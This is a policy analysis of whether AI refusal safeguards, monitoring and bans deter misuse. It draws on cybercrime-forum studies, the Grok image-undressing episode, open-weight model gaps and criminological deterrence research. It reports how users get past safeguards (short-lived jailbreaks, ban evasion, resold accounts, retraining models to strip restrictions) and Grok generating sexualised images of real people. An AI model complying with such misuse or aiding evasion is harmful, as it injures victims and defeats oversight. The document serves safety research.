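These openings help patient people most. A teenager who tries when there is no opening may lose interest, but an aspirant can check every week until something works. Quick repairs therefore work better against opportunists than against aspirants, unless the aspirant's project requires access for longer than each opening lasts.

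A fix may also be incomplete. The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the institute's six-hour jailbreak, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. If an attacker can get past the repaired version by slightly changing the old method, the next jailbreak will take much less effort than the first.

Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak becomes public and the company has no defence against it. With their illustrative figures, the risk took three months to exceed the level the company had set as acceptable, because most people in the simulation need a long time to carry out an attack even with unrestricted AI help. A company that had committed to repairing its safeguards or restricting access within one month would therefore have acted in time. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak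 doesn't prompt more people to attempt attacks, which seems optimistic if the news spreads widely. A company would also have much less time if an attack takes only days, as some cyberattacks might.

Such repairs cannot reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute also doubts that every system with a dangerous ability can have good safeguards, because building a system of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can still delay when that ability becomes cheap and widely available. Governments and companies could use the delay to strengthen other defences, such as by repairing vulnerable software. In December 2025 the institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in ability, which gives a rough idea of how long such a delay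 might last.

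## What do people do after an AI system refuses them?

Tests of safeguards measure how long a skilled attacker needs to get past them, but they don't show what ordinary users do after a refusal. Users might give up, reword the request, try another model, or turn to a search engine or another person. AI companies could measure some of this by checking their records for users who ask again. Outside researchers have had to study places where people publicly discuss misuse or display its results.

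### Complaints on cybercrime forums

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is the nearest thing to a field test. Its data come from CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. A keyword search found 97,895 threads about AI that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. Two people read about 3,200 of these threads closely, and one of the two also went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

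Early on, forum members were excited about "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as free of safeguards and sometimes as specially trained for crime. Many people asked for free access, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners successfully used these chatbots to learn hacking or build working tools. The apparent makers of one well-known product admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot. They had built it on a small open-weight model and thought a jailbroken ChatGPT would do as well or better.

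From early 2024, members began discussing how to jailbreak the mainstream models. This worked at first, but after late 2024 users became frustrated because jailbreaks were harder to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many people did find DeepSeek, a Chinese model, less well protected than the American ones. Members also began to share jailbreaks for open-weight models run offline, where no company could block them. But these models needed powerful hardware, and users found them slower and much less useful.

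Hughes and colleagues think guardrails, their word for refusal safeguards, add enough friction and cost to hinder large-scale misuse by beginners, even where people can get round them fairly easily. They note that this conclusion may seem counterintuitive in a critical paper. They also say that guardrails "do not and cannot deter motivated attackers", and that companies need other security measures.

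A later sample, running to 10 July 2026, supports part of this. Jailbreaks had become more elaborate, apparently because the companies were removing the simpler ones. Many forum members had also started using Anthropic's model Claude to write software. They mostly wanted ordinary code for an illegal business, such as a website or a program to manage accounts. A request like that looks harmless, so a refusal safeguard has little to detect and the user seldom needs a jailbreak.

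### How much the forum study shows

Complaints are good evidence that safeguards get in people's way, but weaker evidence that safeguards prevented crime. Beginners also got little from the unrestricted tools, so they may have lost little when safeguards blocked them. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the skill needed to notice and correct mistakes in AI-written code, and to the ready-made attack scripts already circulating on the forums.

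However, the Dark AI products were much weaker than the leading models, so their failure doesn't show what a beginner could do with an unrestricted version of the best one. To separate the effect of safeguards from that of users' own limits, researchers would need to compare similar users of the same model with and without safeguards, which they can't do using forum posts.

The posts also overrepresent people who are stuck. Someone who gives up after a refusal has no reason to write about it. Neither does someone whose jailbreak works, because publishing it would help the company fix it. So although jailbreaks posted on the forums soon stop working, private ones may last longer. Hughes and colleagues reply that if members had found real success, a trade in tools and services would have followed, as it did with earlier inventions. This argument is fair for people who sell methods, but weaker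 for a government's hackers or a lone person planning violence, who have nothing to sell.

The sampling is also a problem, because a language model picked out 2,603 of the closely read threads, about 81%, in a search for "vibe coding" (getting AI to write software from plain-language requests). Hughes and colleagues found that this group alone would have given a misleading picture, and they used 600 threads from two random samples to correct it. The 2026 update uses only 575 threads and ends in July, and companies have released more capable models since. If beginners failed mainly because they couldn't fix AI's mistakes, a model that makes fewer mistakes would help them more, and refusals would matter more than they did during the study period.

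### Grok and the undressed photographs

In early 2026, a great many people suddenly wanted to misuse Grok, an AI chatbot with almost no safeguards to stop them. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where any user could ask it to alter a photograph. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in real pictures, and it posted the results publicly.

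In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images of all kinds from Grok's account in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about fourteen times as many. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the later images were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and estimated just over three million sexualised images of men, women or children.

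In a separate count, the researcher Genevieve Oh studied the account for 24 hours and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, while the five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). Her rate is similar to the estimate of 1.8 million in nine days, which works out at about 8,300 an hour.

People could already get these pictures elsewhere, but usually with more trouble. In 2023, one seller in the forum study charged $1 for a fake nude or $75 for ninety. Hughes and colleagues take this trade as a sign that safeguards on other image models were working, since few people would pay for something they could easily make themselves. They suggest tracking prices over time to measure how well some safeguards work.

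Low friction can explain only part of the surge. Interest rose sharply after Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. His post was a prompt in Wortley's sense, and each public image may have given other people the idea. Grok also supplied an audience, which matters to someone who wants to humiliate a woman in front of others. The lack of friction let people turn a passing impulse into a published image within moments.

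On 8 January, X limited image-making on the network to paying users, and on 14 January it announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues report that the first restriction significantly reduced the number of images, but they give no later total. The best comparison is the share of the account's images that showed people in minimal attire, which fell from about half in a sample from 25 December to 1 January to fewer than 10% by 13–14 January, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). If the share was also about half at the peak, the number of such images fell by more than four-fifths, because the total was falling as well.

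Most of that drop seems to have come before X announced the second step. AI Forensics inferred that some safeguards were already in place, because a charge for making images would reduce their number but not obviously change what they showed. The charge may also have deterred people by linking their requests to a payment card. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* suggests that investigators could use the charge to trace offenders.

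Users had an easy alternative to Grok's account on X throughout. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that Grok's separate app still made pictures without a subscription after the first restriction. AI Forensics found that the app and website would produce far more explicit images than the X account, including full nudity. Nobody has published a count of private images before and after the change, so we don't know how much of the abuse moved to the app and website. Even if all of it did, the pictures no longer appeared automatically in front of the victim and her acquaintances, although users could still post them.

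On X itself, the account largely ignored requests for bikinis after the second step but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. This is displacement to a somewhat lesser harm, though a victim might reasonably dispute how much less harmful these images are.

### Asking again, or asking a different company

A refused user's easiest option is to reword the request. If the company bans him for persisting, he can look for a new account. Members of the forums in the Cambridge study actively trade in resold accounts and ban-evasion services. During 2026 they also talked more about phone farms and about connections routed through other people's homes, both of which help users get around limits on particular devices. These accounts and tools cost money, and the seller may be a fraud. Hughes and colleagues found a marked increase in scams offering fake access to Claude.

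Switching to another hosted model may be even easier, because companies' safeguards are so uneven. FAR.AI's random search found jailbreaks for the weakest of four leading models at $58 each, but none for the two strongest. A user willing to switch therefore only has to get past the safeguards of the least protected model that can do the job.

According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), researchers at the University of Cambridge found that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, in some cases for help designing explosive devices. The report does not explain why they used several models. They may have switched models after being refused, or different members may have preferred different ones.

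Users may have fewer real alternatives than they see. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lin and others, which found that all 212 criminal AI services it examined ran on eight underlying models. If the provider of one of those models improved its safeguards or cut off resellers, many of the services would get worse at once. This works only while the provider hosts the model.

Highly capable groups can also keep using a model with safeguards. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's coding assistant in an espionage campaign to run widely available hacking tools at greater scale. But critics cited by Hughes and colleagues pointed to a high failure rate.

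### Open-weight models and the price of waiting

Forum members who switched to offline models got worse help, but these models are catching up in at least one field. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

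How much this lag matters depends on how long a person can wait. A thief who wants to use a software flaw before its owner repairs it may have only days, so a model that is six months behind could be useless to him. Someone with a two-year project can wait for an open-weight model that can do what he needs. If the lag in cybersecurity is any guide to other subjects, a refusal by today's best model delays him by about six months. It doesn't delay him at all if an open-weight model is already good enough.

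The UK's AISI has seen only limited progress in defending open-weight models, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this selectively removed the dangerous ability in open-weight protein models, but that the protection did not necessarily survive further training on new data.

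Some offenders go to the effort of retraining a model. Hughes and colleagues cite research by Davy and Lundrigan on dark web forums, where people who make sexual images of children were retraining image models to suit their purposes and remove restrictions. The common method adjusts only a small part of a model and runs on an ordinary consumer computer. These offenders have a lasting motive and a community that shares what it learns, so a technical obstacle that would stop an isolated beginner only delays them.

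### Search engines and human helpers

A refused user can also fall back on the methods people used before chatbots, such as searching the internet. Whether this leaves the user worse off depends on how much more the chatbot would have helped, and for biology the evidence differs by task. In a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit, 153 people with little experience of biology attempted laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four people with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The trial used models from mid-2025, and so few people succeeded in either group that it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

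AISI found a large advantage for a different task, writing a workable plan for recreating a virus. According to Transformer, non-experts with AI help were almost five times as likely to succeed as those with only the internet. These results suggest that a refusal that sends a beginner back to a search engine hinders his planning considerably and his laboratory work perhaps very little. Both findings may not hold for newer models.

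After a refusal, other people are often a better source of help than another chatbot. Newcomers to the cybercrime forums valued the company and sense of belonging as much as the knowledge, and experienced members could supply a finished tool, whereas a chatbot supplied code that needed repair. But a beginner has to find a human helper and persuade him, and the helper may cheat him or report him to the police. Experienced members also mocked beginners who showed off tools they had made with AI. A chatbot is easier to find and less likely to mock a beginner, though the company that runs it may see what he asks. This convenience is one reason a refusal can matter even when other people have the same knowledge.

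### Rebuilding a tool that its makers withhold

A newer alternative is to have AI build what someone has refused to provide. Biological AI tools are specialised models trained on biological data for tasks such as designing proteins. Some developers describe their tool publicly but withhold the code or allow access only to people they have vetted. Replicating such a tool used to require a skilled team, but coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, might now do much of that work.

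*ReproBAIT* (2026) tested whether AI agents could rebuild published tools from a limited description, given training resources and a fixed amount of time and computing. It then measured how well the rebuilt tools performed on data set aside for testing. On the measures used, the agents approached or matched the original's performance for two of the three tools, but no attempt clearly succeeded on the third. Giving agents the full scientific paper instead of just its abstract helped only modestly on one tool and gave no consistent advantage on the others, so publishing less detail might not have done much to prevent rebuilding.

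The test made the agents' task easier than it would be in practice, because a person acting alone would have to find the training data and pay for the computing. There were also some signs that the agents had memorised the tools during their own training, in which case an unfamiliar tool would be harder to rebuild. *ReproBAIT* concludes that withholding code is not enough on its own to control a tool's capabilities, and recommends more research into controlling the data.

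GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that agents can restore some of the abilities developers have filtered out of open biological models. It predicts that vetted access will hold up better than filtering or refusals, but recommends using all three. Most of the best coding agents are hosted services, so the companies that run them can refuse to rebuild a dangerous tool and can see who asked. Someone who turns to one of these agents after the tool's developer refuses them therefore faces a second company's safeguards. This protection will weaken as open-weight agents improve.

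### When switching cancels the benefit

What a refusal achieves depends on how many people give up and on how good the next option is for the rest. Suppose 1,000 people want help with some crime, and 10% of them would succeed with a model's full assistance. Without safeguards there would be 100 successes. If a share *g* give up after a refusal and the others have a chance *p* of succeeding by other means, the number of successes is

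1,000 × (1 − *g*) × *p*.

| Share who give up | Next option just as good (*p* = 10%) | Next option worse (*p* = 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 4 |
| 50% | 50 | 20 |
| None | 100 | 40 |

These figures are invented, but they show that switching to another tool cancels the whole benefit of a refusal only if nobody gives up and the alternative is equally good. The people who made undressed images of strangers on X were probably closest to the top row. Many seem to have acted on a whim, and even a free app would not have given them the same ready-made audience. Fraudsters who want fluent scam letters are closer to the bottom left, because they have a steady motive and almost any model can write a letter.

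People who want to cause mass casualties belong in the bottom row, since by definition they keep trying. Refusing them works only if the help they can get elsewhere is worse, meaning that no unprotected model, search engine or willing expert can supply what they lack. If a leading model is the only source, refusals could prevent a large share of successful attacks without changing anyone's mind. But this advantage may last only until open-weight models catch up, so a company would have to keep checking what those models can do to know whether its safeguard still matters.

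The calculation leaves out a way that switching can harm other people. On a hosted service, a company can see what a person asks, and members of the forums recognised that the police might too. If a refusal leads someone to switch to a model on their own computer, the company can no longer see their requests. If they would have gone on to reveal more, this could be worse than having them keep asking the hosted service and being refused.

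## Does the certainty of being caught deter more than the severity of punishment?

Whether the risk of exposure deters people from misusing a hosted AI model depends on how likely they think they are to be caught and what they expect to happen if they are. Criminologists call these the certainty and severity of punishment. Most think certainty deters more, but the evidence supports a narrower claim.

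### Becker's model

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects more satisfaction from it than from using his time and money in other ways. He wrote the expected utility of an offence as

EU = *p*U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)U(*Y*).

Here *p* is the probability of conviction. *Y* is the offender's income from the offence, including excitement and other psychological rewards as well as money. *f* is the punishment, measured as the sum of money he would find equally unpleasant to lose. *U* converts these sums into satisfaction, or utility.

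Raising either *p* or *f* makes the offence less attractive. A 1% rise in *p* lowers expected utility in proportion to *p*[U(*Y*) − U(*Y* − *f*)], and a 1% rise in *f* lowers it in proportion to *pf*U′(*Y* − *f*), where U′ is the value of one more dollar. Dividing both by *pf* leaves a comparison between

[U(*Y*) − U(*Y* − *f*)] ÷ *f* and U′(*Y* − *f*).

The left side is the average value of a dollar across the whole punishment, and the right side is the value of a dollar to an offender who has just paid it. A risk-averse person values each extra dollar less than the one before, so the right side is larger and severity deters more. Someone who likes risk values each extra dollar more, so certainty deters more.

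The table shows an invented case in which an offence pays 100, the punishment costs 50 and the chance of conviction is 20%. Each entry is the guaranteed sum the offender would find as attractive as the offence, so a lower number means more deterrence.

| Attitude to risk | At the start | Chance doubled to 40% | Punishment doubled to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse (U = √*x*) | 88.6 | 77.9 | 64.0 |
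| Neutral (U = *x*) | 90.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Likes risk (U = *x*²) | 92.2 | 83.7 | 89.4 |

Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believed certainty to matter more. If they were right, his model implied that offenders like risk.

That conclusion depends on how he set up the formula, in which a convicted offender pays *f* but keeps his income from the crime. Suppose instead that he starts with wealth *W*, hopes to gain *g*, and loses that gain if a court convicts him:

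EU = *p*U(*W* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)U(*W* + *g*).

If conviction takes away the loot (*g*) as well as bringing punishment (*f*), a 1% rise in the probability of conviction (*p*) lowers a risk-neutral offender's expected payoff in proportion to *p*(*g* + *f*). A 1% rise in *f* lowers it only in proportion to *pf*, so certainty matters more even though he has no taste for risk. Brown and Reynolds made this objection to Becker's inference in 1973, according to an encyclopedia entry on FindLaw.

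Under Becker's model, if offenders are risk-neutral or risk-averse, a government could also save money on police and courts by catching very few offenders and punishing those few very harshly. Becker saw that this might not work in practice because judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is extreme.

### Distant punishments and perceived risks

Prison usually begins long after the crime, and the years added by a longer sentence come later still. Suppose an offender gives each year in prison 20% less weight than the year before it. Doubling a ten-year sentence would then make the threat only about 11% worse to him, while doubling his chance of receiving the original sentence would make it twice as bad.

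Deterrence also depends on perceived risk, which changes with experience. The criminologist Daniel Nagin wrote in a 2013 essay, quoted on the blog Exploring the Problem Space (2022), that novice offenders perceive a higher risk of punishment than experienced ones. People who get away with a crime tend to lower their estimate of the risk. Warnings may therefore work best during an offender's early attempts.

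Arrest can harm people even if no sentence follows, because family, friends and employers may find out. Criminologists call this deterrent "fear of arrest". It depends much more on the chance of getting caught than on the length of the sentence, which is another reason to expect certainty to deter more than severity.

### Longer sentences and more police

In *Deterrence* (2013), Nagin reported that studies of police presence consistently find a deterrent effect, while studies of increases in already long prison sentences find at most a modest one. An offender goes to prison only if he is caught, charged, convicted and sentenced to prison, and almost all the evidence for certainty concerns the first step. In a later chapter, also titled *Deterrence*, Nagin therefore concludes that the certainty of apprehension is what deters. In his view, the research does not address whether mandatory prison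 after arrest adds any deterrence.

In one of the better studies of long sentences, Helland and Tabarrok examined California's "three strikes" law, which threatened people with 25 years or more for a third serious offence. They compared people who had two qualifying convictions with people who had one and had been tried for a second but convicted of a lesser offence. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among those facing the long sentence, but the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. In Florida, Lee and McCrary looked for a sudden fall in offending at 18, when young people move to the adult courts and face harsher penalties. They found only a tiny drop, which they could not distinguish from zero.

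Sherman and Weisburd ran a randomised experiment in which some crime hot spots received about twice as much police patrol as others. Calls to the police about crime fell by 6 to 13%.

The Californian figure (20%) is larger than the hot-spot figure (13%), but this is weak evidence that severity deters more, because a third strike lengthened the sentence enormously, while doubling patrols may have raised the chance of arrest only a little. The studies also measured different outcomes: arrests in California and calls from the public in the hot spots. Durlauf and Nagin propose a fairer comparison, which varies the chance of apprehension and the length of the sentence while keeping their product constant. None of the studies Nagin describes does this directly, so his case against long sentences depends mostly on their cost and on diminishing returns, since the first year in prison deters more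 than the twentieth.

Severity still matters when the existing penalty is mild. In a randomised trial by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski, people with unpaid fines became much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent threat of even a short jail term. Nagin takes this as a reminder that certainty deters only if the consequence is unpleasant.

He also distinguishes between police as "apprehension agents", who catch people after a crime, and as "sentinels", whose presence discourages crime. He thinks sentinels provide most of the deterrence. Responding to calls rapidly has not led to more arrests, often because the offender has already gone. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. Misusing a chatbot is like fraud in this respect, since the user never sees an officer nearby.

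Tyler's more recent review, *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), ranks certainty first, speed second and severity last. It adds that people's estimates of risk affect their behaviour "often, although not always". Hjalmarsson's analysis of an American survey provides one exception. When young men became old enough for adult courts, their estimate of the chance of jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points on average, but she found no convincing evidence that they offended less.

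### Warnings to computer intruders

The closest online equivalent of a sentinel is a warning shown to someone who is offending or about to offend. Researchers can randomly assign who sees the warning, which is much harder to do with prison sentences.

For *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), Maimon, Alper and colleagues set up computers for hackers to attack. Some of the machines displayed a warning banner after a break-in. The researchers ran two experiments, recording 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers in the first and 3,768 on 502 computers in the second. The banner significantly shortened intruders' visits, but it did not make them leave immediately or return less often. It shortened repeat visits less on computers with a fast connection, which are presumably more useful to an attacker.

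Criminologists use the term "restrictive deterrence" for cases where a person keeps offending, but less often or more cautiously, to reduce the risk. In *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015) tested a banner that said the system was under surveillance. They found that it made intruders less likely to type commands during longer first visits, and described this as modest support for restrictive deterrence.

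Testa and others reported a less encouraging experiment in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*. A banner had no statistically significant effect on whether intruders explored the system or changed file permissions, according to a summary in Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Maimon*. Intruders commonly use software to guess passwords. If software also carries out the next steps, there may be nobody to read the banner, whereas a person typing into a chatbot will at least see the reply.

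### Warnings to people seeking illegal images

Warnings had a larger effect on young men who had not yet committed an offence. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) ran a fake fitness website aimed at men in Australia. It advertised a fake pornography site that offered free access to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. The researchers randomly divided the 528 people who clicked on the advertisement into three groups. One group went straight to the pornography site's landing page. The other two first saw a warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. One of these groups saw only text, and the other also saw a short animation of a man's arrest.

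Of those who saw no warning, 60% tried to enter the site, compared with 43% of those who saw the text and 38% of those who saw the animation. The text cut attempts by a little over a quarter. The further five-point drop with the animation could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

An earlier experiment by the same team used an advertisement for "barely legal" pornography as a substitute for illegal images of children. Of the people who clicked and saw no warning, 73% tried to enter the site, compared with 50% of those who saw a message about police monitoring or criminal law.

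These are good experiments because the participants didn't know that anyone was studying them. But they measured a single click, and nobody tracked whether the men who turned back went to another site. The warning also added friction by filling the screen until the user dealt with it, and it may have appealed to his conscience. The experiments can't separate these effects from fear of arrest.

Warnings may help even where users are hard to identify. In *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues tested different messages on a search engine for Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. In a field experiment covering almost 20 million searches over 140 days, they found that the content of a warning could increase the number of people who sought help. That effect is valuable, but it doesn't show that those people feared arrest.

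### Advertisements against hired attacks

British police have tried a similar approach against "booters", illegal services that flood a website or a person's internet connection with traffic to knock it offline. A month's access typically costs $10 to $20, and many customers are young. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements that appeared when people in Britain searched for booters. The advertisements told young users that such attacks are illegal.

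In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) compared this campaign with arrests, court cases and the closure of booter websites. They used five years of attack records from decoy machines and booters' own published totals to estimate whether attacks fell below the usual seasonal pattern after each event. Their conference slides list advertising among the interventions that worked.

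The evidence on advertising is weaker than a randomised trial would provide. In April 2018, during the campaign, police also closed Webstresser, a large booter, so any fall in British attacks after that could be partly due to the closure.

Highly publicised court cases had no consistent effect on attacks, which fits the view that severity does little. But most of the defendants had run booters, so customers may not have thought the sentences applied to them. Closing a single booter was followed by a significant but short-lived fall in attacks. Two broader actions had longer effects. Attacks fell for 13 weeks after a large hacking forum closed its market for booters, and by a third for at least 10 weeks after the FBI arrested three operators and seized 15 web addresses in December 2018.

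These actions made booters harder to find or use, so the falls do not show that customers had become afraid. *Assessing the Aftermath*, by Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, later studied a global operation of the same kind. Their summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, *Taking Down Booters* (2025), concludes that police probably cannot eliminate booters. The researchers would count it as a success if booters stopped being casual tools for teenagers and became niche services for more committed criminals.

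### Would a ban deter an AI user?

OpenAI and Anthropic say publicly that they monitor for misuse, and both have published reports on accounts they banned. For example, when Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign by GTG-1002, it said it had banned the accounts involved. Security professionals read such reports, but a teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate probably doesn't, and even good monitoring can't deter him if he has never heard of it.

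There is little direct evidence on what users believe. On cybercrime forums, Hughes and colleagues found awareness of possible police monitoring, which suggests that logging worries some offenders. But those who moved to offline models may simply have wanted fewer refusals, and nobody has measured how many people gave up a crime because a company might be watching. Criminals can also be complacent. Booter operators interviewed by researchers in 2014 were unconcerned about the police.

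A ban can be very likely and still deter few people if a new account is cheap. Suppose a company bans 90% of the people who misuse its model, and replacing an account costs a banned user $20 in money and trouble. The expected cost of misuse is then $18. If identity checks raise the cost of a new account to $500, the expected cost rises to $450. Suppose also that one misuser in 10,000 is prosecuted, at a cost of $500,000. That adds $50 to the expected cost, more than the $18 from the easily evaded ban, but a person who has never heard of anyone being prosecuted may treat the risk as zero.

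These figures are invented, but they suggest that making bans harder to evade could deter people more than threatening prosecution more emphatically. A ban would also hurt more if it cut someone off from work saved in the account, or if an employer who paid for the account learned the reason. People fear arrest partly because it is embarrassing, and a ban that only the user knows about doesn't cause that embarrassment.

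Companies can respond faster than courts. An AI service can warn a user within seconds of a harmful request, long before repeated success makes him confident. A person who has tried forty jailbreaks without any reaction has probably concluded that nobody is watching.

A company could test this by adding a sentence about monitoring to a random half of its refusals and counting how many users in each group try again. It should also ask a sample of users what they think happens after a prohibited request. The count alone could mislead, because a person who moves to an open-weight model will look the same in the company's records as one who has given up.

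### Deterring an attack and interrupting it

A monitoring system can both deter an offender, by changing what he decides to do, and interrupt him after he has decided to act, whether or not he feared punishment. The difference matters most for someone who expects to die in his attack.

For such a person *f* is close to zero, because no court can punish him afterwards. A longer sentence, or even the death penalty, changes nothing in the formula. Arrest beforehand would still deprive him of what he wants, which is *g* in the revised version of Becker's model. If he is risk-neutral and an attempt costs him *c* in effort, he goes ahead when

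(1 − *p*)*g* > *c*,

where *p* is now the chance that someone stops him in time. If success is worth 1,000 times the effort to him, he will try unless *p* exceeds 99.9%. A 95% chance of failure would therefore not deter him, but out of a hundred people like him, about 95 would fail.

Publicizing monitoring can make would-be attackers harder to interrupt. If a company announces that it monitors dangerous requests, an opportunist may drop the idea, but someone who wants to cause mass casualties may switch to a model on his own computer. Police face the same choice between uniformed patrols and undercover work, and they use both. An AI company can similarly announce that it monitors requests but keep secret what it flags. The announcement would still warn the most careful would-be attackers away from its model.

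Interrupting a plan also requires speed and someone able to act. Blocking an answer stops one request. A ban stops further help from that account, but the user keeps whatever he has saved. Ending the plan itself usually requires police, so the company must be willing to contact them despite the risk of false alarms. A review of the logs three months later may help a prosecutor, but it comes too late to prevent an attack that took two months to prepare.

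Friction can help even when it discourages nobody, because it gives others more time to notice. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each week of recognising a dangerous project. A 26-week project would have a 26% chance of escaping notice, and a safeguard that doubled its length to 52 weeks would cut that chance to 7%. This calculation optimistically assumes that each week's chance of detection is independent, but someone who knows how to avoid attention in the first week will probably still know in the tenth. It also counts only the weeks that person spends using the company's service. The extra time would give the company little or no further chance to stop a project that takes one weekend, or one that is finished with an offline model.

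## Has situational prevention worked against terrorists?

Economists who study terrorism distinguish between proactive measures, such as capturing terrorists or destroying their resources, and defensive ones. Defensive measures aim to make an attack harder or less likely to succeed, according to *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023). They therefore add friction, and their record is the closest thing to a test of how friction affects people who have lasting motives, plan for months and may be ready to die.

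### Choosing what is feasible

In *Outsmarting the Terrorists* (2006), Clarke and the criminologist Graeme Newman extended situational prevention to terrorism. They argued that terrorists, like burglars, choose among the crimes they are able to commit. A group may want to destroy a parliament but attack a railway station because it can get into the station. Defenders can therefore reduce the group's opportunities without first changing its beliefs.

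The encyclopedia entry *Situational Approaches to Terrorism* lists four kinds of opportunity for terrorists: targets, weapons, tools and facilitating conditions. Tools are the ordinary things an attack requires, such as vehicles, phones, money and false papers. Facilitating conditions are local circumstances that make an attack easier, such as careless identity checks or neighbours who will hide a stranger. An AI system that helps someone plan an attack would count as a tool.

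Clarke and Newman wrote two checklists of what makes targets and weapons attractive to terrorists. EVIL DONE describes targets that are exposed, vital, iconic, legitimate, destructible, occupied, near and easy. "Legitimate" means that the group's supporters would accept the attack, and "near" means close to where the attackers live or operate. MURDEROUS describes weapons that are multipurpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe for the user. A weapon that could in theory kill thousands may still be unreliable, hard to obtain, complicated and dangerous to its user.

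A later chapter, summarised by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, turns EVIL DONE into items analysts can score, so a town can rank its targets before anyone threatens them. ProtectUK, a British counter-terrorism advice service, describes a test of the checklist against real attacks. The second half (destructible, occupied, near and easy), with some additions, helped predict which places terrorists chose. The first half, which includes a target's symbolic value, seemed less useful. In Britain, attacks were deadlier at exposed, occupied places and when the attackers had travelled farther, but these results come from few cases.

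In *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism*, Freilich, Gruenewald and Mandala reviewed research published from 2006 to 2016. They found much support for the approach, but also problems with data and methods that prevent a full test of either checklist or of the claims about tools. The claims about tools, which would cover AI, are therefore among the least tested parts of the framework.

### Screening at American airports

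Hijacking is the best-studied case. In 1972, American passengers could reach the gate without showing a boarding pass, as Koerner recalls in *The Year of the Skyjacker*. From 5 January 1973, airlines had to search every passenger and carry-on bag for weapons. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, Landes (1978) counted 124 actual or attempted hijackings of American airliners from 1968 to 1972, but only eleven from 1973 to the third quarter of 1976. The yearly rate fell by 88%, compared with 57% in the rest of the world.

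To estimate how much of the American fall came from better security, Landes related the number of hijackings in each quarter to the chance of capture, the chance of prison and the length of sentences. He fitted this model to the years before universal screening. He then forecast the later years as if there had been no screening and the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level. The forecast was 41 to 60 more hijackings than the eleven that happened. (His conclusion gives the upper figure as 67, but his cost estimates match 60.)

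Landes's results count against the view, held by some people, that hijacking was a fad that would have passed anyway. He used hijackings in other countries to measure the fad's strength. His model implied that halving the foreign total in the peak years would have reduced American hijackings by 15 to 19%, whereas raising the average chance of capture from 45% to 80% would have reduced them by 55 to 63%. The test is imperfect because other countries were also tightening security.

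Screening was expensive. Landes put its net cost at $194 million up to late 1976, or between $3.2 million and $9.3 million for each hijacking it deterred, without counting passengers' time. On his figures, screening was worth its cost only if a hijacking did at least $77,000 of harm, in 1974 dollars, to the average passenger on board.

Several other things changed around the same time. Cuba, the favourite destination, made hijacking a crime in 1970, and in February 1973 it agreed with the United States to return hijackers or put them on trial. Part of the wave was also ending before universal screening began. In November 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 and was never found. Seventeen others then tried to extort a ransom and escape by parachute, and all failed. Landes adds that a change to the planes' rear doors made such a jump much more dangerous.

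### Criminal and political hijackers

Most hijackers in Landes's data wanted a free trip to Cuba or a ransom. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero asked in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (2005) whether terrorists responded the same way. They collected data on 1,101 hijacking attempts worldwide from 1931 to 2003 and analysed in detail 826 that took place before 1986. They classed 123 as terrorist because the hijackers made political, economic, religious or social demands.

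Their method, a Cox proportional hazards model, estimates how a policy changes the rate of new attempts:

rate of new attempts = baseline rate × e^(β × policy + other factors).

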